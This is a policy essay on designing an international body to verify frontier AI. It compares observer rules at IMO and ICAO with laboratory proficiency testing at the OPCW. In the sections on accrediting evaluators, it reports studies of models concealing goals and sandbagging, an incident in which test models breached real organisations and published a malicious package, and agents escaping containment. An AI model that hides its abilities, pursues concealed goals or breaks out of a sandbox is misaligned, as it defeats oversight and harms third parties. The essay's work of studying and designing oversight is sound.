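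Bengio chaired the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the EU's panel. Ressa told governments that the UN Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of risks. These links help the three bodies share expertise quickly, but they also make agreement among them weaker confirmation than if different people had reached the same conclusion from different evidence. A declaration form would record each of Bengio's posts, but it would not capture the concern Tucker and colleagues raised about the UN report's priorities, which they think mirror the research interests of its most prominent members. Scientists usually become prominent by pursuing one set of questions for a long time, and a panel could hardly ask its chair to stand aside from the subject he knows best. A panel that wants leading scientists will therefore have to balance their research commitments through the rest of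 its membership.

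## Observer and consultative status

Unlike an expert on a panel, who speaks only for herself, an observer speaks for the organisation that sent her, and nobody expects her to be impartial. For example, a shipowners' association attends a meeting on fuel rules because its members will have to buy the fuel. States learn from observers what a rule might cost before they adopt it, but the decision stays with the states because observers have no vote.

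This division can blur, as it does in shipping. Shipping companies have far more chances to speak than their observer seats alone would give them, largely because governments also include company staff in their delegations.

### How an organisation gets in

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, gives "consultative status" to international non-governmental organisations, including trade associations as well as charities. An individual shipping company does not qualify and has to participate through an association.

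Under the guidance on IMO's *NGOs* page, the head of an organisation applies for consultative status by writing to the Secretary-General and enclosing a completed questionnaire, which must arrive by 1 March. The Council, a governing body of 40 states, considers applications once a year, usually in the summer, and the Assembly of all member states must approve its decision. An applicant must show considerable expertise, an ability to contribute to IMO's work, and a membership that usually covers more than one region. It must also show that it has no access through another organisation that already has the status. Shipowners have at least eight associations at IMO, several of which each represent a single type of ship, even though this last condition should stop one interest from holding several seats. In early 2025, 89 organisations had consultative status.

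According to Transparency International (2018), an anti-corruption group, organisations with consultative status at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) can read confidential documents, put papers on the agenda, and speak in the Assembly, the committees and the working groups. They can also join the correspondence groups that work between meetings. IMO does not limit how many people they send. They cannot vote, but IMO normally decides by consensus, so lacking a vote matters less than it would in a parliament.

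Governments can still negotiate without observers present. In April 2025, IMO's environment committee voted to approve rules on ships' emissions. The head of Intertanko, an association of tanker owners, complained that governments had shut non-governmental organisations out of much of the discussion, according to Riviera's *MEPC 83 outcomes on greenhouse gas, plastic and URN*.

The IMO Council sometimes grants status provisionally, for up to two years, and then reviews it. In July 2025 it gave provisional status to The Ocean Cleanup, an environmental group, according to IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025). At the same session it gave full status to the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which had completed its provisional period.

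IMO also reviews organisations that already have consultative status and can withdraw it. Marine Link (2003) reported that in June 2003 the Council decided to withdraw the status of Greenpeace International and two legal associations, though they kept it until the Assembly could make the final decision that November. Greenpeace had consultative status about 15 years later, having either kept or regained it. The rules require organisations to support IMO's activities and to be in complete harmony with its "spirit, functions and principles". Transparency International objected that a campaign group could face expulsion for criticising the agency in public, which is part of such a group's ordinary work.

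The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, admits outside organisations to its meetings by invitation. It publishes lists of organisations that "may be invited to attend suitable ICAO meetings" and notes that it does not officially classify them as observers. ICSA (2019), a coalition of environmental groups, asked governments to let organisations apply instead, with no limit on their number. It also wanted ICAO's environmental committee to meet in public.

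Invitations let officials keep a technical meeting small and choose people who know the subject, but an organisation that is not invited has no published criterion on which to base a complaint. Participants value their places. CANSO (2020), the trade association for air traffic control providers, tells members in a brochure that representing it in ICAO's panels and working groups "enables you to influence key decisions". This may exaggerate the influence, but it shows why CANSO thinks members should volunteer.

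The IPCC, which assesses climate science, lets non-profit organisations apply to be observers. They can attend its plenary sessions and nominate authors, but they have no say in approving the text. The non-profit rule keeps out companies but not trade associations, most of which are non-profit.

### Equal rights and unequal resources

IMO does not charge observers for their status, and in 2025 the Council decided against introducing fees, but taking part is still expensive. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, has two representatives who attend nearly all the committee, sub-committee and working-group meetings, according to its *NI at IMO*. A small charity may not be able to spare one. Several working groups often meet at the same time, so an organisation with one delegate cannot attend them all.

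Psaraftis and Kontovas estimated in *Influence and transparency at the IMO* that Japan spent about $150,000 to send more than 40 people to London for a single week in April 2018. The estimate excludes the research behind the papers Japan submitted. IMO has since made remote participation permanent, which saves the cost of flights but not of engineers' time.

Papers matter because other delegations have to respond to their proposals. Psaraftis and Kontovas counted 10,146 submissions to IMO from 2010 until about 2019. The United States, Japan and Germany submitted the most. An observer ranked fourth, the association of classification societies, which are private firms that inspect and certify ships. Greece, whose shipowners control the world's largest fleet, ranked 18th. A large stake evidently does not make a delegation active unless somebody also pays for technical staff. The count does not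 measure how many of the papers changed a rule.

Environmental groups can send large delegations to meetings that matter enough to them. The Clean Shipping Coalition brought 29 people, more than any other observer organisation, to the April 2018 session that adopted IMO's first climate strategy. Psaraftis and Kontovas give a combined total of 47 delegates for the shipowners' associations, although their figures for the individual associations add up to 52. Transparency International found a much wider gap when it looked at the latest meetings of all five IMO committees, with 312 delegates from trade associations, 64 from civil society and 101 from labour organisations. The gap is most likely wider there because campaigners concentrate on a few meetings while industry covers them all.

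These totals exclude industry staff who attend as members of government delegations. At the April 2018 session, seven of Japan's 45 delegates came from its shipowners' association, five of Brazil's came from the mining company Vale, and four of Denmark's 24 came from the shipping company Maersk. These advisers can speak for the state if its government allows it.

A company can therefore have staff in several delegations at once. DNV GL, a classification society, had four people in Germany's delegation, four in Norway's and two in its own association's. People can also switch delegations from one meeting to the next, and the official list does not always name their real employer. Psaraftis and Kontovas found an employee of another classification society, Lloyd's Register, listed only as an officer of a marine professionals' association. Academics also benefited from the loose rules. Researchers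 from University College London were listed under the same association without their university's name.

### The argument over corporate capture

In October 2017 InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate policy, accused the shipping industry of capturing IMO. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* (2017) reported that InfluenceMap had examined delegate lists, meeting submissions and outcomes. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) reported that 31% of the nations at the environment committee's most recent meeting had direct business interests in their delegations. The think tank also accused three trade associations, led by the International Chamber of Shipping, of lobbying to delay any climate regulation until 2023.

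Transparency International published an assessment six months later. It rated IMO on nine qualitative indicators, using documents, informal conversations with more than 20 people and a questionnaire sent to the agency. It found that IMO did not regulate how governments chose their delegates, and that delegates did not have to declare their other jobs. Its most striking example was the Marshall Islands, which has one of the world's largest ship registers. In July 2017, eight of the country's 12 delegates worked for the private company that runs the register under contract. Transparency International argued that such employees can decide their government's policy, which it called "partial privatisation" of policymaking.

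Kitack Lim, then IMO's Secretary-General, replied to InfluenceMap that the make-up of delegations was "entirely a matter for the countries themselves", according to Marine Link's *IMO Contests ‘Corporate Capture’ Report* (2017). He added that the 77 organisations then in consultative status provided balance by representing many different viewpoints, which is hard to reconcile with 312 delegates against 64. IMO's rules do leave governments free to choose their delegates, but the critics were objecting to that freedom.

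The better defence of the practice is that governments add specialists from industry to make the regulations technically sound, as the Nautical Institute's *The IMO* explains. A small state with a large ship register may have few officials who understand engines.

The International Chamber of Shipping and BIMCO, another accused association, also disputed the allegations. Psaraftis and Kontovas, two maritime academics, sided with them on one point. InfluenceMap had scored companies and associations partly on their websites, social media and chief executives' statements, and deducted points for opposing stricter efficiency standards for new ships. An association with a genuine safety concern about a standard would have scored as badly as one that was stalling. The two academics found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow IMO down, and suggested that influence was too fragmented for anyone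 to move quickly. They based this largely on their own experience of the environment committee and described their results as conjectures.

The delegate counts seem reliable, and nobody in the dispute appears to have challenged them. It is much harder to show that the delegates' presence affected decisions. InfluenceMap's 31% counts a country with one company adviser among dozens of officials the same as the Marshall Islands. Six months after the accusation, IMO adopted a target of cutting shipping's total emissions by at least half by 2050, which a fully captured agency would probably have avoided. But the target was not binding on any ship, and the bad publicity may have contributed to its adoption.

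The dissertation *Explaining industry influence in the International Maritime Organization* concludes that the beliefs and norms delegates take for granted do more than formal rules to both enable and limit industry's power. If that is right, a new AI body could copy IMO's rules and get worse results, because its delegates would not yet share habits of restraint. It would have to write down limits that an older agency leaves to custom.

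### What IMO changed

In 2018, journalists at IMO could not name a speaker without the speaker's consent, and the official reports seldom recorded who had argued for what. Transparency International pressed for wider public access, which countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Panama opposed, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO urged to consider public access reform*. The Council later agreed to let journalists quote delegations, as Lloyd's List's *IMO loosens media rules in transparency push* reported.

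In July 2024 the IMO Council decided to stream its plenary meetings and publish its documents, except papers that the submitting government or organisation asks to keep private. It excluded working and drafting groups from streaming, according to IMO's *Council, 132nd session (C 132), 8-12 July 2024* (2024). Delegates negotiate much of the wording in these groups. For IMO meetings in general, the agency publishes submissions only after the session ends, when outsiders can no longer respond to them.

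The Council also adopted a code of conduct for delegates and observers in 2024, but it covers harassment rather than conflicts of interest. Transparency International had asked for a code enforced by an ethics committee, for state representatives to show they had no conflicts of interest, and for IMO to consider quotas to balance the observers. The public can now watch delegates speak in the Council but may still not know who pays them.

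### What AI bodies do now

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science involves outsiders through joint sessions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference. Members met representatives of industry and technical organisations there to identify good practices for automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members published their points of agreement two months later.

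NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center, says the Center's contributions draw on work "in close concert with industry". It adds that the preliminary consensus reflects many of the Center's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. American companies could therefore influence the Network both by attending and through their government's earlier work, much as shipping companies do at IMO. This is not improper, but a list of outside attendees would show only part of industry's contribution.

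The Seoul meeting in July 2026 also took place alongside a machine-learning conference, and this time civil-society organisations joined the industry representatives. Around then, the Network completed guidance for third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping logs. An evaluator who influenced this guidance would find it easier to follow than a competitor who works differently. In their accounts of the meeting, neither NIST nor the AI Security Institute names the outside participants or explains who selected them. The arrangement looks more like ICAO's system of invitations than IMO's system of applications. How participants are chosen matters little while the Network only gives advice, but it would matter a good deal if inspectors began to apply its guidance to companies.

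The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance used a much more open method. Over six months, it collected more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals before governments and others met in Geneva in July 2026. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue.

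The respondents were self-selected, so the ranking does not show what companies or the public think in general. It still gives a reason not to treat observers as substitutes for governments that lack the staff to take part. A verification body with many observers might hear a great deal about dangerous capabilities but very little about whether a poorer country can train its own evaluators.

A written submission costs far less than a delegate in London, but the submitter has no right to see the next draft or answer a rival's argument. In September the Dialogue's two co-chairs condensed the first cycle into an 18-page summary. The next co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings at the session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Center's analyst points out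 that the process's breadth makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

### Observer rights in a verification body

A body that verifies frontier AI would write standards, investigate particular cases and reach judgements. Observers could help a lot with writing standards but do a lot of harm when the body reaches judgements, so it would make sense to give them fewer rights at each successive stage.

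Standard-setting should be open to any organisation that meets published criteria, because developers know whether a proposed test is practical and evaluators know how a developer might game it. Experience in shipping suggests that all participants, including advisers on government delegations, should declare their employer and source of funds, and that an organisation should have people in only one delegation at a time. It also suggests that the body should publish papers before the meeting and pay for some groups to attend.

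Observers should not see the questions in a secret test, because a developer could train its next model on them. In a post published with the Seoul guidance, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards. The same rule would work for observers.

Open standard-setting lets developers push for rules that favor their own models. If the body is deciding how well a model must perform on a mock network before extra safeguards apply, a developer that already knows its next model's score can argue for a threshold just above it, and its technical reasons may sound convincing. The states would still decide, but they would need a record of who proposed each threshold and some advice from people who don't sell models.

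Case files need much tighter rules because they might contain a data centre's job logs, details of an unreleased model or a working method of attack. A rival developer with observer status would have a commercial interest in reading them. Observer status alone should not entitle anyone to see a case file, but the body could show part of one to an outside specialist whose help the case requires, who has no stake in the result and who accepts a duty of confidentiality.

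When the body judges a product, the developer should have no observer rights and should not sit in on the inspectors' deliberations. The developer does need a chance to correct mistakes, but it can do this as a party to the case, by receiving the draft findings and replying in writing by a deadline.

This exclusion will fail if it covers only people who formally represent the company. A developer could still have one employee attend for a trade association and another advise its home government. Shipping companies and classification societies already use these routes legally. The exclusion would therefore have to cover associations the developer belongs to and national advisers it employs or pays. Excluding the developer's home government would be much harder, since states would found the body and probably finance it.

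### Checking a body whose files are closed

Observers who cannot read the case files cannot tell whether inspectors apply the standards fairly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has this problem in its verification work. It has audited how well its members carry out its rules since 2016, and it reports that it had completed 168 audits by its 2026 summer session. The public can read an audit report only if the audited state agrees. The IMO Council encouraged states to agree in 2024, 2025 and 2026, which suggests that many have not. A campaign group with full consultative rights can therefore take part in the debate on every rule without knowing whether the auditors are lenient.

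The objection is strong, but opening the files to all observers would be a poor answer. Rivals would learn trade secrets, and companies would give inspectors as little as the law allowed. A better default would be to publish a reasoned summary of every case, including who ran the tests, what access they had, what they concluded and what kinds of information the body withheld. Unlike IMO's reports, these summaries should not require the inspected party's consent.

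Someone would still have to check that the summaries are honest. Observers without a commercial stake could nominate a few reviewers to read a random sample of complete files under a duty of confidentiality. Suppose the body closes 60 cases in a year and the reviewers read 12. If the inspectors mishandled six of the 60, the reviewers have about a 75% chance of drawing at least one, assuming they can recognise a mishandled case. If the inspectors mishandled only one case, to favour a powerful company, the chance falls to 20%. Random checks are more likely to expose repeated mishandling than a single favour, so an inspector whose superiors tell her to drop a finding would also need somewhere outside the body to report it.

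## Accrediting outside laboratories and evaluators

A reviewer can check from an inspector's complete file that she followed the procedure, but usually cannot tell whether her test missed something. To address this, chemists have long used blind tests, in which an examiner adds a known substance to a sample and checks whether a laboratory finds it without being told what is there.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the treaty that has banned those weapons since 1997, tests outside laboratories on samples whose contents it already knows and keeps a list of those that have proved their skill. It does this because its inspectors may need to know whether soil from a bombed village contains traces of sarin, and the accused government will probably dispute the result. AI evaluators face no comparable test, although there is a voluntary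 standard and California has some new laws. An American agency's approval of an evaluator in 2025 also set an awkward precedent, because a frontier developer bought almost half of the evaluator four months later.

### Earning a place on the list

Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The applicant needs accreditation from a recognised body, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, which covers areas such as staff training, calibration and record-keeping. This accreditation shows that the laboratory is properly run, but not that its chemists can find a trace of nerve agent in diesel-soaked soil.

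The OPCW uses proficiency tests to assess outside laboratories. An experienced laboratory prepares the samples and another helps mark the results. Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, describe the test from the perspective of a participant, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The preparers add several chemicals related to chemical weapons, at 1 to 50 parts per million, and often add diesel or other substances to hide them. The treaty covers whole families of chemicals, so a participant must consider hundreds of candidates. It must confirm each finding with at least two analytical techniques.

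*OPCW Proficiency Test* (2014), by Konopski, Liu and colleagues on the OPCW's staff, describes a test held in 2000. Participants had 15 days to complete it. They also received blanks, samples of the same water or soil without the planted chemicals, so that they could tell those chemicals from the background. Participants lost a point for missing a planted chemical, but they failed the whole test if they reported one that could not have been there. The OPCW's own laboratory analysed the samples in parallel, without its senior analyst, because he had watched them being prepared.

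In the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, the preparers added seven chemicals to the samples. The OPCW (2026) gave an A to the 12 regular participants that identified all seven with enough evidence and a B to the eight that identified six. Three laboratories that found more than they missed got a C, and two that found fewer than half got a D. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of them.

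To win designation, a laboratory must get three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. If every test has seven chemicals and a laboratory's misses are unrelated to one another, a laboratory that misses 2% of planted chemicals would meet this standard about 93% of the time, one that misses 10% about 36% of the time, and one that misses 30% less than 1% of the time. A single test would separate these laboratories much less well, because even the one that misses 10% would get a perfect score almost half the time.

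Designated laboratories normally must take a test every year. If one performs badly, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw its designation, and either way stops sending it real samples. Four of the 29 designated laboratories were under suspension in March 2026, according to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). Judging by the published grades, they are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before taking the next test.

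New laboratories can take part without being graded. Five did so in the 58th test, including government laboratories from Kenya and Tanzania. The OPCW also pairs developing laboratories with established ones and exchanges staff between them. These arrangements give countries without a long history in the field a way onto the list without lowering the standard.

### From the test to a real sample

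Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state's representatives or the facility's staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse it on site where possible. If they need outside analysis, the OPCW's Director-General selects laboratories from the list, and at least two must analyse the sample. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, the inspectors divide the sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one as a reference, the inspectors use two on site, and five remain for outside laboratories.

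Most of the OPCW's designated laboratories belong to governments, and many belong to armed forces. They include Porton Down in Britain, a laboratory of the Russian military and Iran's Defense Chemical Research Laboratory. The OPCW tests the laboratories' competence and limits any one government's influence by selecting the laboratories for each case itself and using more than one. It does not disclose which ones it selects.

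The OPCW can also hide a known sample among the real ones to check a laboratory's work. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found BZ, a different agent from the one Britain had named. The OPCW's Director-General replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample prepared by the OPCW. The control had worked as intended, but confidentiality made it easy for a government to present one finding out of context.

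The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, has a similar network of about two dozen laboratories in addition to its own near Vienna. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton cloths to collect tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA replaces the site's name with a code before it sends the cloths out, so the analysts do not know whose plant they are judging. It also uses samples with known contents to check the laboratories. An AI evaluator would usually know whose model it was testing, because a model's style, tools and interface usually reveal its developer.

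### Two laboratories with the same blind spot

Using two laboratories helps only if they make different mistakes. In the 54th test, Koester and colleagues at Livermore nearly misidentified a chemical because an entry in a widely used reference library was wrong. Their instrument produced a pattern that closely matched the entry, but when they made the chemical it named and ran it through the same instrument, they got a different pattern. Further work identified the unknown as a related compound with the same atoms in a different arrangement. Two competent laboratories that trusted the library could have made the same misidentification and taken their agreement as confirmation.

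Suppose two AI evaluators each miss a dangerous capability in 10% of the models that have one. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of those models.

Now suppose half of each evaluator's misses come from a method they share, such as the same weak way of prompting the model. The shared method fails in 5% of cases, and both evaluators miss the capability. In the other 95%, each evaluator misses it about 5.26% of the time, for a total miss rate of 10%. These separate misses coincide in about 0.26% of all cases, so both evaluators miss the capability in about 5.3% of cases overall.

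Out of 1,000 dangerous models, two evaluators that share a method would pass 53, instead of the 10 they would pass if they worked independently. Adding a third evaluator that uses the same method would still leave about 50. A body that wants a useful second opinion should therefore record evaluators' methods when it accredits them, and choose pairs that work differently.

Laboratories that work separately can still miss the same items, because some items are harder than others. In the 58th OPCW test, nine of the 25 regular participants failed to score on the same chemical, while between two and four failed on each of the others. An international body could use results like these to estimate how often AI evaluators miss the same problems, rather than assume that sign-off from two evaluators amounts to two independent checks.

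The body would also have to decide in advance what to do if the evaluators disagree. If an alarm from either one is enough to delay a release, and each raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless models, two independent evaluators would delay 19% of harmless models, and developers would have good reason to object. A third evaluator with a different method could settle the disagreement if the release can wait.

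### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

Most parts of the chemical system have a plausible counterpart in AI.

| Chemical analysis | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Quality accreditation | An assessor checks staff skills, records, computer security and containment of tests |
| Planted chemicals and blanks | Reference models with a hidden capability or fault, and similar models without one |
| Blind analysis against a deadline | Evaluators do not know which models have something hidden, or what it is |
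| Marks only for documented findings | Evaluators submit settings, transcripts and failed attempts with each result |
| Designation for a type of sample | A published scope, such as testing cyberattack capability with access to model internals |
| A portion for the inspected state | A frozen copy of the tested model in secure storage |
| Analysis by at least two laboratories | Tests by two evaluators with different methods |

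Researchers have already built reference models of this kind. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could use the model only as an outside customer would, without access to its internals or training data. An accrediting body would therefore have to state what access an evaluator had when it passed, because the same people may fail with less access.

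In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues made some models hide their abilities during tests, and a separate team could not reliably identify them. If an international body used this task as an entrance examination for evaluators, it might have to reject every applicant. That would be better than certifying people for a job nobody can yet do reliably, but the body would need to leave the task out of its published scope until evaluators improve.

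The scope of accreditation should distinguish between kinds of claim as well as kinds of danger. OpenAI separates claims about whether a model has a capability, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. An evaluator who is good at drawing out a model's biological knowledge may be poor at breaking its safeguards. The OPCW designates laboratories separately for environmental samples and for samples from the human body for the same reason.

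Evaluators would also need a secure place to work. In 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a sealed environment, beginning with image analysis. A similar facility could hold reference models and let evaluators test them without taking copies away. In real assessments, evaluators need protection too, because a developer that hosts the model may be able to read their questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' privacy has had too little attention compared with the security of the developer's model.

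### Where the comparison with chemistry breaks down

Developers keep changing their models, whereas a planted chemical stays the same from one laboratory to the next. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. A second evaluator can repeat the work on a frozen copy of the model that the first one tested. But the results would not show how a version released a week later behaves, so the body would still need a rule on which changes require a new test.

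Evaluators' skills also go out of date. Someone who was excellent at questioning a chatbot may not know how to test an agent that works for days with its own tools. AI evaluators cannot wait ten years for an examination on agents, but the OPCW's experience suggests that an examining body can take that long to add a new subject. Between 2016 and 2024, it ran seven exercises and a trial test on toxins from living organisms. It then held a second voluntary trial, on ricin, which the OPCW (2026) still describes as a step towards an official test.

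Test items can leak into a model's training data, and the model's score may then measure memory instead of ability. SecureBio, a non-profit evaluator that tests models for biological risks, keeps some tasks private and compares each model's scores on the private and shared tasks. It also puts unusual marker text into its tests to look for leaks, and gives developers summary scores so that they cannot tell which tasks the model failed.

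Reference models would need similar care, since an evaluator who knows last year's planted fault can look for it without having improved in general. Learning that a reference model misbehaves whenever a prompt mentions a certain city, for example, teaches an evaluator almost nothing about other models. Reuse does less damage in chemistry, because a chemist who has learned to recognise a compound can use that skill on real soil. The compound for which the library gave a misleading result in the 54th test was among the seven in the 58th, and 22 of 25 regular participants scored on it.

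The most serious problem is disputes over the correct answer. The OPCW knows what the preparers put in the sample, but the maker of a reference model knows only which capability she planted, not what else the model can do. If an evaluator reports a different ability, it could be a false alarm or a real discovery. The OPCW partly addresses this problem with non-scoring chemicals, which participants reported five times in the 58th test without gaining marks. An examiner of AI evaluators could likewise leave unexpected findings unscored and ask other evaluators to try to reproduce them.

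A planted capability may also be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training, so an evaluator that passes could still miss the second kind. The examiner could check this by comparing evaluators' accreditation scores with what later emerges about real models they tested, though collecting enough cases might take years.

### The Network's joint tests

The national institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have made a first attempt at comparing their work. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model to learn how differences in method affected the scores. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and the model's tendency to invent facts missing from a text.

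A larger exercise on languages followed in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants tested two openly available models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. An AI judge graded the answers and people reviewed them.

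The participants found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that the AI judge's agreement with human reviewers varied too. They concluded that testers needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the human reviewers. The design makes it hard to compare the institutes themselves because participants largely handled languages they knew, so a poor score in one language could come from the model, the translation or the reviewers.

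The July 2025 exercise on AI agents had one part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud and another on cybersecurity. Its aim was to improve evaluation methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Testers had to examine both an agent's answer and how it got there, because an agent can complete a task by an unsafe route. Australia drew on researchers from five outside groups, including the companies Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs, so private evaluators contributed through a national institute.

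None of these exercises was a proficiency test, because nobody planted a known fault, graded the institutes or suspended one that did badly. But the Network has practised coordinating many teams to test the same models, which is difficult. It could add a reference model to its next exercise and keep the first set of grades private, just as the OPCW does not score its trial participants.

The Network's written guidance would support only a narrow accreditation for now. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that a computer can grade and that use existing questions, mostly to measure what a model can do. It leaves out safeguards, agents, how a model tends to behave, and whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. An evaluator could follow all of the guidance without having shown the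 ability to run the test in which a model attacks a mock company network.

The guidance sensibly calls for evaluators to grade answers in a comparable way, but lets them vary prompts and settings when they want to see a model's best performance. This preserves some of the variety that makes a second opinion useful. Evaluators who use the same AI judge could still miss the same things. The Network recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample, which would catch some of these misses.

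### Who accredits AI evaluators now

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has developed the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies it in its own work. The evaluator asks for enough access to a developer's model, including versions without safety filters, and states publicly if it did not get that access. It chooses its own methods, controls its conclusions, and discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest. A developer can ask the evaluator to remove confidential business information from a report but cannot have an unfavourable result removed.

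In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and evaluators signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites early adoption of AEF-1 by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The signatories want evaluators inside companies not to be owned by frontier developers or have other significant business with them.

AEF-1's main strength is its rules on money, ownership and editorial control, the area where the OPCW's system is weakest. Such rules would be hard to apply to a military laboratory. But SecureBio's account does not describe a blind examination, and a scrupulous evaluator with a weak method could follow every rule and still miss a dangerous capability. SecureBio also reports on its own compliance and does not mention an outside body that checks it.

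The US government's first choice of an outside evaluator shows how quickly an evaluator's independence can change. In February 2025, Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers, announced that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as its first approved third-party evaluator. Developers could have Scale test their models and, if they wished, share the results with the institute. Scale and the institute would develop the test criteria together.

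In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The sale presumably didn't change what Scale's engineers knew about testing, but it gave Meta's rivals an obvious reason not to show them unreleased models. The conditions in the September 2026 letter would probably have disqualified Scale even before the sale, because it already did business with developers. An accrediting body should require evaluators to report changes in ownership immediately and should suspend them while it reviews the change, just as the OPCW suspends a laboratory for poor results.

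California has gone furthest in law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require evaluators inside companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. As of late November 2026, the group does not appear to have published its recommendations.

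A registry is a useful start because buyers and regulators can use it to see who claims to do this work. Whether a listing is good evidence of skill will depend on what the state requires of evaluators before adding them. The experts' question about adequate audits matters more for judging skill, since California cannot grade evaluators until it has decided what a good evaluation contains.

The proposed Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte supports it, and the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. Without a national scheme, a foreign government that wants to rely on an American evaluator has to decide for itself how much to trust a California registration or a voluntary standard.

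### Failures of competence and of independence

Several AI tests in 2026 failed because nobody had sealed the test environment properly. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. The tests involved Irregular, an outside AI security company.

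This was a failure of competence. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a financial interest caused it, and an evaluator with no ties to any developer could have made the same mistake. Doing the work in-house would not have reliably prevented it either, given that OpenAI's agents escaped in July. A proficiency test on finding dangerous capabilities might also have missed the weakness, because a team can be excellent at eliciting a model's hacking skills but careless about what the model can reach. Accreditation for cyber tests should include a containment check. Before each test, an assessor could run a harmless program that tries every route to the outside internet, and stop the test if the program gets through.

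Shipping has had more trouble with independence. Classification societies often certify ships on behalf of the government whose flag the ship flies, but the shipowner chooses and pays the society. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, which the Italian society RINA had certified, broke in two off Brittany and spilled thousands of tonnes of heavy fuel oil. In 2012 France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction over the disaster because it had carelessly renewed the ship's certificate.

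When a surveyor misses corroded steel, outsiders seldom know whether the surveyor lacked skill or time, or was reluctant to lose a client. Port authorities partly solve this problem by tracking how the ships approved by each classification society fare at inspection. Their inspectors board foreign ships, detain those with serious defects, and record which society certified them. The European and North Atlantic port authorities publish the societies' performance, so a society with many detained ships gets a poor record whatever the cause. An AI body could keep a similar record of evaluators whose approved models later caused serious incidents, though it would have far fewer cases to draw on than port authorities do.

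A fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exposed another weakness. For years PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, announced its audits of PIP's quality system in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. Courts argued for years about TÜV's responsibility. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers like TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records, but had to act on signs that something was wrong.

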